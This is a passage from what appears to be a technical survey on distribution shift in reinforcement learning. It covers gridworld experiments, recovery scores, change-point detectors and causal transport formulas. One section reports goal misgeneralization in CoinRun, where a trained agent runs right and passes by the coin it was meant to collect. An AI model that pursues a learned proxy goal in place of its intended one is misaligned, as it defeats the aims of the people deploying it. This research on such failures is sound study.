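To compare all five shifts in one place, Wibowo and colleagues built a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one target. The agent moves one cell at a time or stays put, and it sees only the cells around it. They trained three kinds of agent. DQN learns the value of each action from stored experience, while A2C and PPO adjust a policy using experience from that policy alone. Each agent trained for 400 episodes, and after episode 250 one mechanism changed:

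- **Initial state:** The agent started on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom.
- **Observation:** The agent's view shifted by one cell in both directions, with the cells that fell off one edge reappearing at the other.
- **Policy implementation:** The agent chose its actions from rounded numbers.
- **Dynamics:** The obstacles, which had been still, moved one cell at every step.
- **Reward:** The rewards for moving, hitting an obstacle and reaching the target went from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1.

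The table shows the mean success rate over the 150 episodes after the change, followed by a recovery score explained below. Both are averages over five runs.

| Changed mechanism | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (last 50 episodes before the change) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Initial state | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.59 / 0.57 |
| Observation | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
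| Policy implementation | 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| Dynamics | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 0.45 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| Reward | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.68 / 0.54 |

DQN recovered better from moving obstacles than from any other change, but moving obstacles hurt PPO most. The displaced view caused a steep fall in DQN's performance and hardly any in PPO's. Which shift was worst therefore depended on the learning method.

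PPO was still improving at episode 250, so its success rate rose slightly after the observation shift but would have risen more without it. DQN's losses are also larger when measured against runs with no shift than against its own earlier episodes. Over all 400 episodes, its mean success rate was 0.687 with no shift and 0.639 with rounded numbers. The first 250 episodes were identical, so the gap implies a success rate of about 0.99 over the last 150 episodes without a shift, compared with 0.87 after rounding.

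Success rate makes it hard to judge how well agents handle the reward shift. Under the new rewards, the total penalty for eleven moves is larger than the reward for reaching the target. If standing still carries no penalty, an agent that starts eleven or more moves away does best by staying where it is, so a lower success rate could be a sign that it has adapted well.

These figures come from testing one change, of one size, for each mechanism. Wibowo and colleagues report wide variation between runs, and several differences between methods are small compared with that variation. The contrast between DQN and PPO under moving obstacles is the largest in the table, but the experiment doesn't isolate its cause.

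### How the recovery score works

An average over 150 episodes can be the same for an agent whose performance dips and recovers as for one that slowly gets worse. *RL-ViGen* and similar benchmarks avoid this problem by freezing the policy, but when an agent keeps learning, the way its performance changes matters. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* also argues for tracking performance over time, using time series analysis. Wibowo and colleagues instead summarize the change in a single number between 0 and 1, the shift adaptation score.

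The score needs performance on a scale from 0 to 1, which success rate already satisfies. Write B for the mean before the shift, M for the mean after it, L for the lowest value after it and E for the value at the end. The calculation has three steps:

1. Adjust the mean after the shift towards the mean before it: F = M + (B − M) × (1 − M) / (2 − M).
2. Find the recovery time T, which is the time from the shift until performance reaches a target (here 0.90) after its lowest point. If performance never reaches the target, T is the full length H of the period after the shift. If it never fell below B, or never fell below the target, T is 0.
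3. Combine the results: score = √(F × E) / [1 + (T / H) × (1 − (E − L)) × (1 − E)].

High performance raises the numerator, and slow recovery raises the denominator, which lowers the score. This penalty is smaller if the agent's performance has risen far from its lowest point or ends near 1.

An agent with a success rate of 0.9 before the shift might average 0.6 afterwards, fall as low as 0.4 and end at 0.8 without reaching the target. Then F = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.686. The numerator is √(0.686 × 0.8) = 0.741 and the denominator is 1 + 1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.12, so the score is 0.741 / 1.12 = 0.66.

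The formula can give a higher score to an agent that loses more performance after a shift. If the agent's success rate had been only 0.7 before the shift, with the same record after it, its score would fall from 0.66 to 0.63 even though it lost less. If instead only its lowest point changed, to 0.2, its score would rise to 0.69, because a deeper dip makes the rebound larger. These cases support Wibowo and colleagues' recommendation to report the separate measurements next to the score, as do DQN's results. DQN had a higher mean success rate after the rounding of numbers than after the obstacles began to move, but a lower score, because it ended at 0.77 rather than 0.91.

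They also measure the immediate effect of a shift, as the difference between the last value before it and the first one after. This measurement is not very informative in this experiment, because each recorded success rate is an average over the preceding 50 episodes, so one new episode can change it by at most 1/50, or 0.02. The largest immediate drop they report is 0.02. The first 49 values after a shift also include successes from before it, which makes the early part of each decline look more gradual than it was.

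### CoinRun and the goal an agent learned

Success rates and scores measure how much performance an agent loses, but not what it is trying to do when it fails. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) shows this difference in agents trained with PPO on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. During training the levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

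For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, but it usually passed the coin by. It seemed to have learned to move right instead of to get the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that the agent remains capable in the new environment but pursues something other than the reward it trained on.

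In the five-part scheme, moving the coin is an initial-state shift because the coin's position is part of the level when an episode begins. How jumping works, how the screen shows the level, and the reward of 10 for touching the coin all stay the same.

A variant of the two-room robot shows why training couldn't settle which goal the agent learned. The robot gets a reward for ending in the room with the charging dock, and the camera shows where the dock is. During training, the dock is always in the right room, so the rules "go right" and "go to the dock" produce the same actions and the same expected reward of 0.93. In deployment, the dock is in the left room in half of the episodes. In those episodes, "go right" earns 0.07 and "go to the dock" earns 0.97, so their averages across all deployment episodes are 0.50 and 0.95. More training episodes with the dock in the right room would not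 have helped, because the two rules choose different actions only in states that training never included.

If the modeller leaves the dock out of the state, the same change looks like a reward shift, since ending in the right room now earns a reward only half the time. An engineer might then look for a fault in the rewards, even though the robot had learned the wrong rule.

The type of shift therefore explains where the new situations came from and rules out some causes, such as a change in the physics of the game. It also suggests varying the starting states in training as a remedy. It doesn't explain why the agent learned "move right" when "get the coin" fitted the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to the learning method's inductive biases, and expect agents to favour goals that rely on simpler features or offer more frequent feedback.

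The label "initial-state shift" also doesn't distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Unfamiliar obstacles at the start of a level would be an initial-state shift too, and an agent that fell into them would also miss the coin. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's behaviour is more probable under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward or under a mixture of arbitrary policies. If reward is low and the first mixture fits better, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. The result depends on which rewards and policies are included in the mixtures. They calculated the mixtures explicitly for a small grid world, but in CoinRun they inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour.

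The goal "run to the wall" would explain the main result as well as "move right" does, and the researchers needed further tests to favour the second. They also found that the part of the agent that estimates future reward and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is a simplification to say the agent learned one goal. The agent did not ignore the coin completely, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

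Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. Agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze needed more variety. They kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

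The later paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on the original, ambiguous levels, where the coin was always on the right, and then continued to learn in the changed levels without receiving reward information there. The paper reports that this agent generalized to the coin. This result is not directly comparable with the original test, in which the agent had no access to the changed levels before evaluation.

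## What statistical tests detect and what they leave unexplained

In the experiments so far, researchers knew which mechanism had changed because they had changed it themselves. Someone running a warehouse robot knows only that its data look different or that its rewards have fallen. Wibowo and colleagues leave open the problem of inferring the changed mechanism from such effects. Statistical tests are used earlier, to establish that something has changed and roughly when.

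### False alarms and detection delay

Even when working normally, the two-room robot ends 7% of its one-step episodes without a reward, so any detector will sometimes mistake chance failures for a change. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines the false-alarm rate as the reciprocal of the mean time to a false alarm while the system is still normal. A detector with a rate of 0.001 per episode raises a false alarm once every 1,000 episodes on average. The detection delay is the time from a change to the first alarm after it. Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

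The cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM, keeps a running total W that starts at zero. After each observation x, it updates the total to

W ← max(0, W + log[p₁(x) / p₀(x)]),

where p₀ is the distribution before the change, p₁ is the distribution after it, and the logarithm is natural. It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Suppose the robot's mean reward falls from 0.93 to 0.75. An episode with a reward adds log(0.75 / 0.93) = −0.215, and an episode without one adds log(0.25 / 0.07) = 1.273. The average addition is −0.11 before the fall, which keeps W near zero, and 0.157 after it, which makes W climb.

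This second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which measures how easily they can be told apart from data. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard result for a small false-alarm rate α. With a threshold of |log α|, the delay is about |log α| divided by the KL divergence, and no detector with the same false-alarm limit can do much better in the worst case. If we accept one false alarm per 1,000 episodes, the robot's threshold is 6.9 and the delay is about 6.9 / 0.157 = 44 episodes.

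CUSUM in this form requires p₁, which an operator rarely knows in advance. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016), an early treatment for MDPs, likewise starts from one model for before the change and one for after. Bayesian detectors can relax this requirement. They keep a probability for each possible time since the last change and update it with every observation. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) adapts one to MDPs with finitely many states, where it predicts the next observation from the frequencies seen so far. The paper's lower bound on the delay also has the KL divergence in the denominator, so small changes take long to detect with this method too. The analysis assumes that changes don't depend on what the agent has done, which would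 be false for a motor that wears out with use.

### Tests that use only rewards

A two-sample test compares a recent batch of data with an older one and needs no model of either. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For rewards of 0 and 1, this gap is the difference between the shares of zeros. For the robot, it is 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) applied this test to a pair of learning agents. One agent sees a goal colour and sends a message to the other, which has to move to the matching landmark. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers either gave the landmarks new colours or changed which landmark earned the reward. Their detector, PPR, smooths the returns, measures how much they have recently varied, and tests whether that variation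 has changed.

PPR took an average of 251 episodes to detect the new reward and 262 to detect the new colours, over three runs each. The new reward is a reward shift, and the new colours are an initial-state shift if they are part of the state. An operator who received either alarm could not tell which change had caused it.

Without the variation step, the detector seemed faster, with delays of 104 and 52 episodes. But it also raised about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, compared with about ten for PPR. At that rate of one every 67 episodes, we would expect an alarm soon after the change by chance. The test on raw returns instead missed the change in four of six runs. Its threshold is √(−log α / m), where m is the number of recent values and α is the significance level. With m = 10 and α = 0.0002, as used in these runs, the threshold is 0.92, so the test detects a change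 only if the two batches barely overlap. To detect the robot's gap of 0.18 at the same significance level, m would have to be about 263.

A density-ratio classifier makes the same comparison by learning to predict whether a sample came from the older or the recent data. If the distributions are the same, it can do no better than guess. If they differ, its predicted probabilities can be used to estimate the ratio between the two densities.

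In *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train such a classifier on sequences of rewards. Their method, DEER, is for agents that learn from stored experience, some of which goes out of date when the environment changes. After an alarm, DEER estimates how much the value of each stored action has changed and favours the older experiences whose values have changed least.

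Duan and colleagues present the classifier as a monitor of the dynamics, although its only input is rewards. They reason that if the policy and the distribution of initial states are fixed, a change in the distribution of trajectories must come from the dynamics, and that the trajectories determine the rewards. This reasoning also requires a fixed reward function, but their problem formulation allows the reward function to change. The policy is also only approximately fixed, because the agent keeps learning.

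In tests on four simulated robots, DEER improved performance by 11.54% over the best competing replay method. When the researchers doubled the size of the shift for HalfCheetah, the gain was 22.53%. These are good results for the replay scheme, but every shift was a change in friction and joint damping, so the researchers never tested whether the classifier would mistake a new reward for new dynamics. That mistake might matter little for DEER's own purpose, since a new reward also makes old experience outdated, but it would matter to anyone using the classifier to diagnose what changed.

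*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) examines a quantity closer to the agent's decisions, the optimal Q-function, which gives the best achievable expected return after each action in each state. The test uses recorded data to check whether this function has changed. It can disregard changes in the distribution of states or in the policy that collected the data, because they don't affect the function. Dynamics and rewards both affect it, however, and Li and colleagues leave separate tests for the two to future work. They applied their method to a study that sent activity prompts to medical interns. In some specialties, learning only from data after the detected change led to an average of about 100 more steps per person per day.

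### Detectors built on a model of the dynamics

Many deployed agents receive no reward signal, but their transitions can still be tested. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, set out the problem of detecting changed dynamics and proposed a detector that learns to predict a sequence of observations, then monitors its prediction errors. A large error may mean that something has changed or that the transition was always hard to predict.

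In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) deliberately use one score to detect environments whose transitions differ from those in training and states in which the agent had too little training or outcomes are very uncertain. An alarm could therefore mean that a robot's motor has weakened or that the robot has entered a situation its training didn't cover, and these call for different remedies.

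They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which ranks each new error against errors from the training environment, and describe the result as a guaranteed rate of detection. This claim is too strong, because a threshold computed from normal transitions can limit how often normal transitions cause an alarm, but how often a real shift causes one depends on the shift. For example, a shift that changes the rewards but not the transitions would cause no more alarms than usual.

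*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten trained policies in each. The faults in the main comparison are noisy readings, missing readings, an abrupt shift in the observed values and a stuck actuator. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a moment after the fault as more abnormal than a fault-free one, so guessing would score 0.5.

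Mittag and colleagues' own detector, ACTI, had the highest average score, 0.958. It combines a model that predicts the next state with one that predicts the previous state. PEDM, an established detector that uses an ensemble of dynamics models, scored 0.917, and a version of CUSUM that monitors each state variable separately scored 0.740. A control version of ACTI with only the next-state model did about as well as the full version and raised alarms sooner, so the team recommends the simpler version.

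They also found a flaw in a common way of evaluating detectors. Prediction errors tend to grow during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so comparing a detector's later scores with its earlier ones can make it look better than it is. They instead compared each score with the score at the same time step in a fault-free run from the same random seed. In an earlier benchmark, this correction reduced one detector's evaluation score from 0.90 to 0.54.

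These numbers don't measure whether a detector can identify the fault. ACTI gives a single score, whether the fault is a noisy sensor or a stuck actuator. In the actuator test, the log contained the command but not the actuator's actual movement, so the fault looked like a change in the dynamics. In the three sensor tests, the researchers altered the observations after recording them, so the agent never acted on a false reading, whereas a deployed agent would.

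Good detection may even depend on different faults looking alike. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) use two statistics, the mean of an episode and its similarity to a summary of the training data. They report accuracy about 5 percentage points above strong competitors with roughly one six-hundredth of the computation. They attribute this to many kinds of anomaly affecting the same few simple statistics. Anomalies can therefore be detected with little computation, but those statistics will often be of little help in telling one kind from another.

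### Testing rewards and transitions separately

*DARLING* (Detection Augmented Reinforcement Learning; Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) wraps an ordinary learning algorithm and keeps a separate record for each possible source of change in a small MDP. For every combination of state, action and step within the episode, it stores the series of rewards that followed and, for each possible next state, a series of ones and zeros recording whether the agent went there. A change in the environment then changes the mean of at least one series. The two-room robot with one-step episodes has four reward series and eight transition series.

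A good learner soon stops taking poor actions, so some of these series would receive almost no data. DARLING therefore regularly inserts probing episodes in which the agent acts at random, and it uses the results only to test for change. The random actions also expose changes that would not show up under the agent's usual behaviour. If any test raises an alarm, DARLING resets the learner and empties every series at the end of the episode.

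The guarantee limits regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy for each episode. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, N changes and T episodes, regret grows no faster than √(SAH³NT), apart from logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their upper bound requires that random actions reach every state at every step with at least a fixed probability, and that changes are far enough apart for the tests to collect enough data. It also requires a detector that limits the probabilities of any false alarm over all T episodes and of a late detection.

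In experiments of 50,000 episodes averaging up to 659 abrupt changes, DARLING collected more reward than every competitor, although most of the experiments violated the theorem's assumptions. One competitor, MASTER, tests whether the learner's losses exceed their theoretical limit. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that, in a small MDP, this test would need over 10¹⁹ episodes before it could raise an alarm. Testing the rewards and transitions directly is far more practical, at least when the states are few enough to list.

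### Three causes of the same fall in reward

Return to the robot whose mean reward falls from 0.93 to 0.75 over one-step episodes. Each of these faults would produce exactly this fall:

- **Weak motor:** "Switch" succeeds with probability 0.643 instead of 0.9, so the expected reward is 0.7 × 0.643 + 0.3 = 0.75.
- **Missed payments:** The owner pays on only 80.6% of the occasions when the robot ends in the right room, so the expected reward is 0.93 × 0.806 = 0.75.
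- **Faulty camera:** The camera shows the wrong room with probability 0.2, so the expected reward is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.75.

A new starting distribution cannot be the whole explanation. If the robot starts in the left room with probability p, its expected reward is 0.9p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.1p, which is never below 0.9. A fault in how the policy is implemented could be the whole explanation, for example if it replaces two in seven "switch" commands with "stay".

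No test that uses only one-step rewards can distinguish these faults, however many episodes it uses. The mean of a 0-or-1 reward determines its whole distribution, and these faults all produce the same mean.

Suppose the operator adds a floor sensor that reports the robot's true room. The table shows what each fault would do to four measurements.

| Measurement | Before | Weak motor | Missed payments | Faulty camera |
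|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera agrees with floor sensor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| "Switch" from the left room succeeds | 0.9 | 0.643 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Robot receives a reward after ending in the right room | 1 | 1 | 0.806 | 1 |
| Robot ends in the right room | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Each of the first three rows describes one mechanism and changes under only one fault. The last row combines several mechanisms, so it distinguishes the missed payments from the other two faults but cannot distinguish those two from each other.

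These measurements can also shorten the detection delay. Before the change, the robot always received a reward in the right room, so a single missed reward proves that something has changed. A missed reward now occurs in 18% of episodes, so the first takes five or six episodes on average, compared with 44 for CUSUM on the rewards to detect the change. The camera change can be detected about as quickly. The weak motor takes longer to detect because switches sometimes failed before the change too. CUSUM on switches from the left room would need about 41 episodes.

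### What a causal model adds

When several mechanisms may have changed, a causal model can be used to divide the change in performance among them. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The calculation replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each replacement. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) applies Shapley values to changes in the distribution of a single variable.

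Suppose the robot's motor weakens to a success rate of 0.5, and the probability that the robot starts in the left room falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Its expected reward becomes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.85, a fall of only 0.08. Applying the motor change first lowers the reward by 0.28, and applying it second lowers it by 0.12, so the motor's average share is −0.20. The starting room's share is the average of +0.04 and +0.20, or +0.12. The reward fell only slightly because the change in starting room offset more than half of the loss from a serious motor fault.

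A mechanism receives a share of zero if it hasn't changed or if its change has no effect on performance. The method requires the causal graph and estimates of each mechanism before and after the change as inputs, so errors in those estimates carry over into the shares.

A causal model also predicts how a policy will perform before anyone has tried it. In a two-step episode with any of the three faults from the table, the robot could follow its camera on both steps, or follow it on the first step only, then stay if it was rewarded and switch if it was not. If camera errors are independent from step to step, the expected rewards on the second step are as follows.

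| Fault | Follow the camera | Follow the last reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weak motor | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Missed payments | 0.801 | 0.670 |
| Faulty camera | 0.795 | 0.975 |

If the camera is faulty, following the last reward is much better, because the reward still identifies the room correctly. If the owner is missing payments, following the last reward makes things worse, because the robot leaves the right room whenever a payment fails to arrive. An operator who knew only that the mean reward had fallen to 0.75 would have no basis for choosing.

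The right repair also depends on the cause. A new motor would not help a robot with a dirty camera, and retraining the robot from scratch would discard a correct estimate of how well its motor works. DARLING discards such estimates after every alarm, although its separate tests could often indicate which are still accurate.

### How far separate tests can go

A fair objection is that locating the fault in the three-fault example depends mostly on the floor sensor. Once the true room is recorded, ordinary tests on transitions and rewards can locate the fault without a learned causal graph. DARLING's own series would be enough to distinguish a weak motor from missed payments. A weak motor changes the transitions after "switch", whereas missed payments leave all transitions unchanged and lower the mean reward for staying in the right room to 0.806.

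An operator would have to read the two kinds of series together, because DARLING groups rewards by state and action but not by next state. Either fault lowers the mean reward for switching from the left room, to 0.643 with the weak motor and 0.726 with the missed payments. An operator who tested only that series could mistake a weak motor for a change in the rewards.

Causal assumptions also cannot supply information that the data lack. If the log contains only one-step rewards, a causal graph is not enough to tell the three faults apart, but it can show which further measurement would separate them. In a fully observed MDP, the standard division into transitions and rewards already provides most of this guidance, although that division is itself a causal assumption about which variables produce which.

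The objection is weaker when the agent has only its camera. Suppose an engineer runs separate tests but treats the camera image as the state, and the camera starts showing the wrong room 20% of the time. A switch from "left" then seems to succeed 69% of the time instead of 90%, so the transition test suggests a motor fault. But the robot also seems to change rooms 42% of the time when the image shows "right" and the robot chooses "stay". An engineer who knows that "stay" never moves the robot would suspect the camera.

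The test alone cannot establish that the camera is faulty. One-step records of images, actions and rewards would fit equally well if the camera were fine and the starting room, the movements and the rewards had all changed. A faulty camera requires one change instead of three, which is a reason to prefer that explanation. Whether data can ever settle such a choice depends on the assumptions behind the identifiability theorems.

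## Selection diagrams and what carries over to a new environment

An operator who has traced a robot's trouble to its motor still has months of records from before the fault. Many of them describe the camera, the starting room and the rewards, which have not changed. Selection diagrams help determine which old measurements still hold, which ones the operator has to repeat, and how to combine the old and new data. This calculation, known as transport, computes a causal quantity in a target environment from data gathered partly or wholly in others.

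### Marking the mechanisms that may differ

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, consider researchers who can run experiments in a source population but can only observe a target population. Bareinboim and Pearl represent both populations with a selection diagram. This is a single causal graph with an extra node for each variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations, either in its equation or in the distribution of its noise. Each extra node has an arrow into its variable.

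Suppose the two-room robot moves to a new warehouse, and its engineer suspects that only the dynamics differ there. The literature usually labels selection nodes S, but S already stands for the state here, so N marks the selection node:

```
S  ──>  O  ──>  A
S  ──>  S′ <──  A
S, A, S′  ──>  R
N  ──>  S′
```

Drawing N means only that the dynamics might differ. The engineer makes stronger claims by leaving nodes out. With no node pointing to O, the engineer is asserting that the camera works the same way in both warehouses. By also leaving out nodes at S, A and R, the engineer asserts that how the starting room is chosen, the policy and the reward are the same in both.

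If the engineer is unsure about the camera, the cautious choice is to add a node there too, which means measuring the camera again. Putting a node at every variable makes the old data useless because, as Bareinboim and Pearl point out, the engineer can then find an effect in the target only from the target's own data.

Selection diagrams also assume that the graph has the same arrows in both environments, although the equations behind those arrows may differ in any way.

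### From separation to a transport formula

A conditional probability carries over to the new environment if the diagram shows that the selection nodes are separated from the outcome, meaning every path between them is blocked. Holding a variable fixed blocks the paths through it, except those on which two arrows meet head to head at that variable. Such a path is blocked there unless we hold fixed the variable or one of its effects.

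Take a set of variables Z, an action X and an outcome Y. Delete all arrows into X, because an experimenter who sets X overrides its usual causes. If X and Z together now block every path from the selection nodes to Y, then Z is "S-admissible", and

P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z),

where the star marks the target. The effect within each level of Z is then the same in both environments.

Bareinboim and Pearl illustrate this with a trial in Los Angeles that measures how a treatment X affects an outcome Y at each age Z. The people of New York are older on average, and nobody has run the trial there. If the cities differ only in the distribution of ages, the effect in New York follows in three steps:

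1. Split the effect by age: P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | do(x)).
2. Treatment does not change anyone's age, so replace P*(z | do(x)) with P*(z), which New York's own records supply.
3. Age is S-admissible, so replace P*(y | do(x), z) with P(y | do(x), z), which the Los Angeles trial supplies.

The result is a transport formula, Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z). It matches the familiar practice of reweighting a trial by the target's age distribution, but it is correct only when Z has the right causal role. The table shows how the formula changes when Z has a different role.

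| What Z is, with a selection node pointing to it | Effect in the target |
|---|---|
| Age, which affects the outcome | Σ_z P(y \| do(x), z) × P*(z) |
| Language skills, which reflect an unrecorded age but affect neither treatment nor outcome | P(y \| do(x)), with no correction |
| A biological marker that the treatment changes and that affects the disease | Σ_z P(y \| do(x), z) × P*(z \| x) |

The recorded data could be identical in the first two rows, but reweighting by language skills would still be a mistake. New Yorkers with a given level of skill would tend to differ in age from people in Los Angeles with the same level, and age is what shapes the response. Arrows from N and age both point to language skills, so holding skills fixed opens a path between N and age that was blocked.

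In larger graphs, a formula can combine several terms from experiments in the source with several from observations in the target. Bareinboim and Pearl give a procedure that returns a correct formula whenever one exists. If it finds none, the assumptions and the permitted kinds of data do not determine the effect, however large the samples are.

### The robot in a new warehouse

The robot's next state has the same causal role as the biological marker, since it lies between the action and the reward. For a given starting room and action, the steps are:

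1. Split by the next room: P*(r | s, do(a)) = Σ_s′ P*(r | s, do(a), s′) × P*(s′ | s, do(a)).
2. Once S, A and S′ are fixed, no open path leads from N to the reward, so take the first factor from the old warehouse.
3. The dynamics may differ, so measure the second factor in the new warehouse. If the robot chooses its own actions from its camera, nothing hidden affects both its action and the result, and P*(s′ | s, do(a)) equals the recorded P*(s′ | s, a).

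The starting room and the camera are also separated from N, so their old probabilities still apply. Suppose the engineer finds that "switch" now succeeds 60% of the time and "stay" still never fails. The policy of switching when the camera shows left then has a predicted value of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72, down from 0.93.

The engineer has to check "stay" because N points to the whole transition mechanism. If the new floor sloped so that staying in the right room worked only 80% of the time, the value would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66.

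For this one policy, transport saves little data. A hundred episodes contain about 70 switches from the left room, so the prediction has a standard error of about 0.041. Averaging the rewards from those episodes would give a standard error of 0.045. Transport is more useful when the new warehouse records no rewards, or when the engineer wants to compare policies that nobody has run there. For example, if switching from the right room also succeeds 60% of the time, a robot that always switches would earn 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

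### Several time steps

Over several steps, the unchanged mechanisms still carry over, but the distribution of states does not, because every state after the first depends on the transition mechanism and therefore on N.

In the old warehouse, the robot began its second step in the left room with probability 0.07. In the new one, it is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The expected reward on the second step is therefore 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.72 = 0.888. An engineer who corrected the motor but reused the old distribution of rooms would predict 0.07 × 0.6 + 0.93 = 0.972.

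The safe procedure is to put the new transition probabilities into the Bellman equation and recompute everything that depends on them. With one step left and no discounting, the left room is worth 0.6 and the right room 1. With two steps left, the left room is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.44 and the right room 2. The policy's value over two steps is 0.7 × 1.44 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.608, compared with 1.923 in the old warehouse. The same calculation can also be used to search for a new best policy, because it gives the result of every action in every room.

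### When the log omits a cause of the action

So far, the robot has chosen its own actions from what its camera showed. Logs of human decisions are harder to use, because they may omit a confounder, an unrecorded cause of both the action and its outcome. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues show where the error comes from by writing out two averages over a confounder u:

- Recorded average: E[R | s, a] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s, a)
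- Effect of the action: E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s)

The recorded average and the effect differ only in their weights. The recorded average weights each u by how common it was among the cases where somebody chose the action, and the effect weights it by how common it is overall.

Suppose a human operator drives the robot in the new warehouse. The robot's battery is full in half the episodes and low in the other half, whichever room the robot starts in. From the left room, a switch succeeds with probability 0.9 on a full battery and 0.3 on a low one, which averages to 0.6. The operator can see the battery light, which the log doesn't include, and switches 80% of the time when the battery is full but 20% when it is low.

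Among the recorded switches, 80% took place on a full battery, so the recorded success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. With this rate, the transport formula predicts a value of 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 = 0.846, but a robot that ignores the battery will earn 0.72. A longer log would only make the estimate of 0.78 more precise. If the log included the battery light, the engineer could calculate the success rate at each level of charge and weight the two equally, which gives the correct rate of 0.6.

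A confounder can also reverse the ranking of two treatments. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic that gives one treatment to its oldest patients, a fifth of the total, and another to everyone else. For one value of their model's parameter, none of the older patients recover and 37.5% of the others do, so the second treatment looks better in the clinic's records. If the clinic gave everyone the same treatment, 40% would recover with the first and 30% with the second. The first looks worse in the records because only the oldest patients received it, and they would not have recovered with either.

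The test for S-admissibility deletes the arrows into the action because conditioning on a recorded action can open a path that disappears when the action is set by experiment. Suppose two warehouses differ only in their operators, so the only selection node points to the action, A. The battery also has an arrow into A, so conditioning on A opens a path from the selection node through the battery to the next room. Recorded success rates can therefore differ between the warehouses even though the motors and batteries are the same. When an experimenter sets the action, this path disappears and the effect carries over unchanged.

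### Bandits that start with data from elsewhere

In a bandit problem, each choice earns a reward but does not affect the next situation, so transport is simpler to try out there than in a full MDP.

*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) considers an agent that has a causal graph, a list of the mechanisms in each source environment that may differ from the target's, and data from any mixture of observations and experiments in the source environments. An action sets one or more variables, and some variables may be impossible to set. In one example, the agent must treat heart disease in Boston using data from Houston, where unrecorded habits such as exercise may differ. It can prescribe a drug for blood pressure, a drug for diabetes or both, but it cannot set blood pressure directly. Park and Lee conclude from the graph alone that the agent needs to consider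 only plans that set whether the patient takes the blood-pressure drug, with or without also setting whether the patient takes the diabetes drug.

Several incomplete sources can sometimes supply one answer. Park and Lee give a graph with variables A, B, C and a reward Y, in which the agent can set A but not C. Researchers only observed the first source, which differs from the target in how A arises. They ran a randomized experiment on A and C in the second, which differs in how C arises. The effect of A in the target is then

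P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_{b,c} P¹(c | a, b) × P²(b, y | do(a, c)).

The first source supplies the response of C, and the second supplies everything else.

When the sources do not determine an effect exactly, Park and Lee calculate bounds for it. In the operator's log, for example, the operator switches in half of the episodes that start from the left room, and 78% of these switches succeed, so a successful switch occurs in 39% of all these episodes. Nobody knows what a switch would have done in the other half. The true success rate is therefore between 0.39, if all of those switches would have failed, and 0.89, if all would have succeeded. This puts the value of the robot's usual policy between 0.7 × 0.39 + 0.3 = 0.573 and 0.7 × 0.89 + 0.3 = 0.923.

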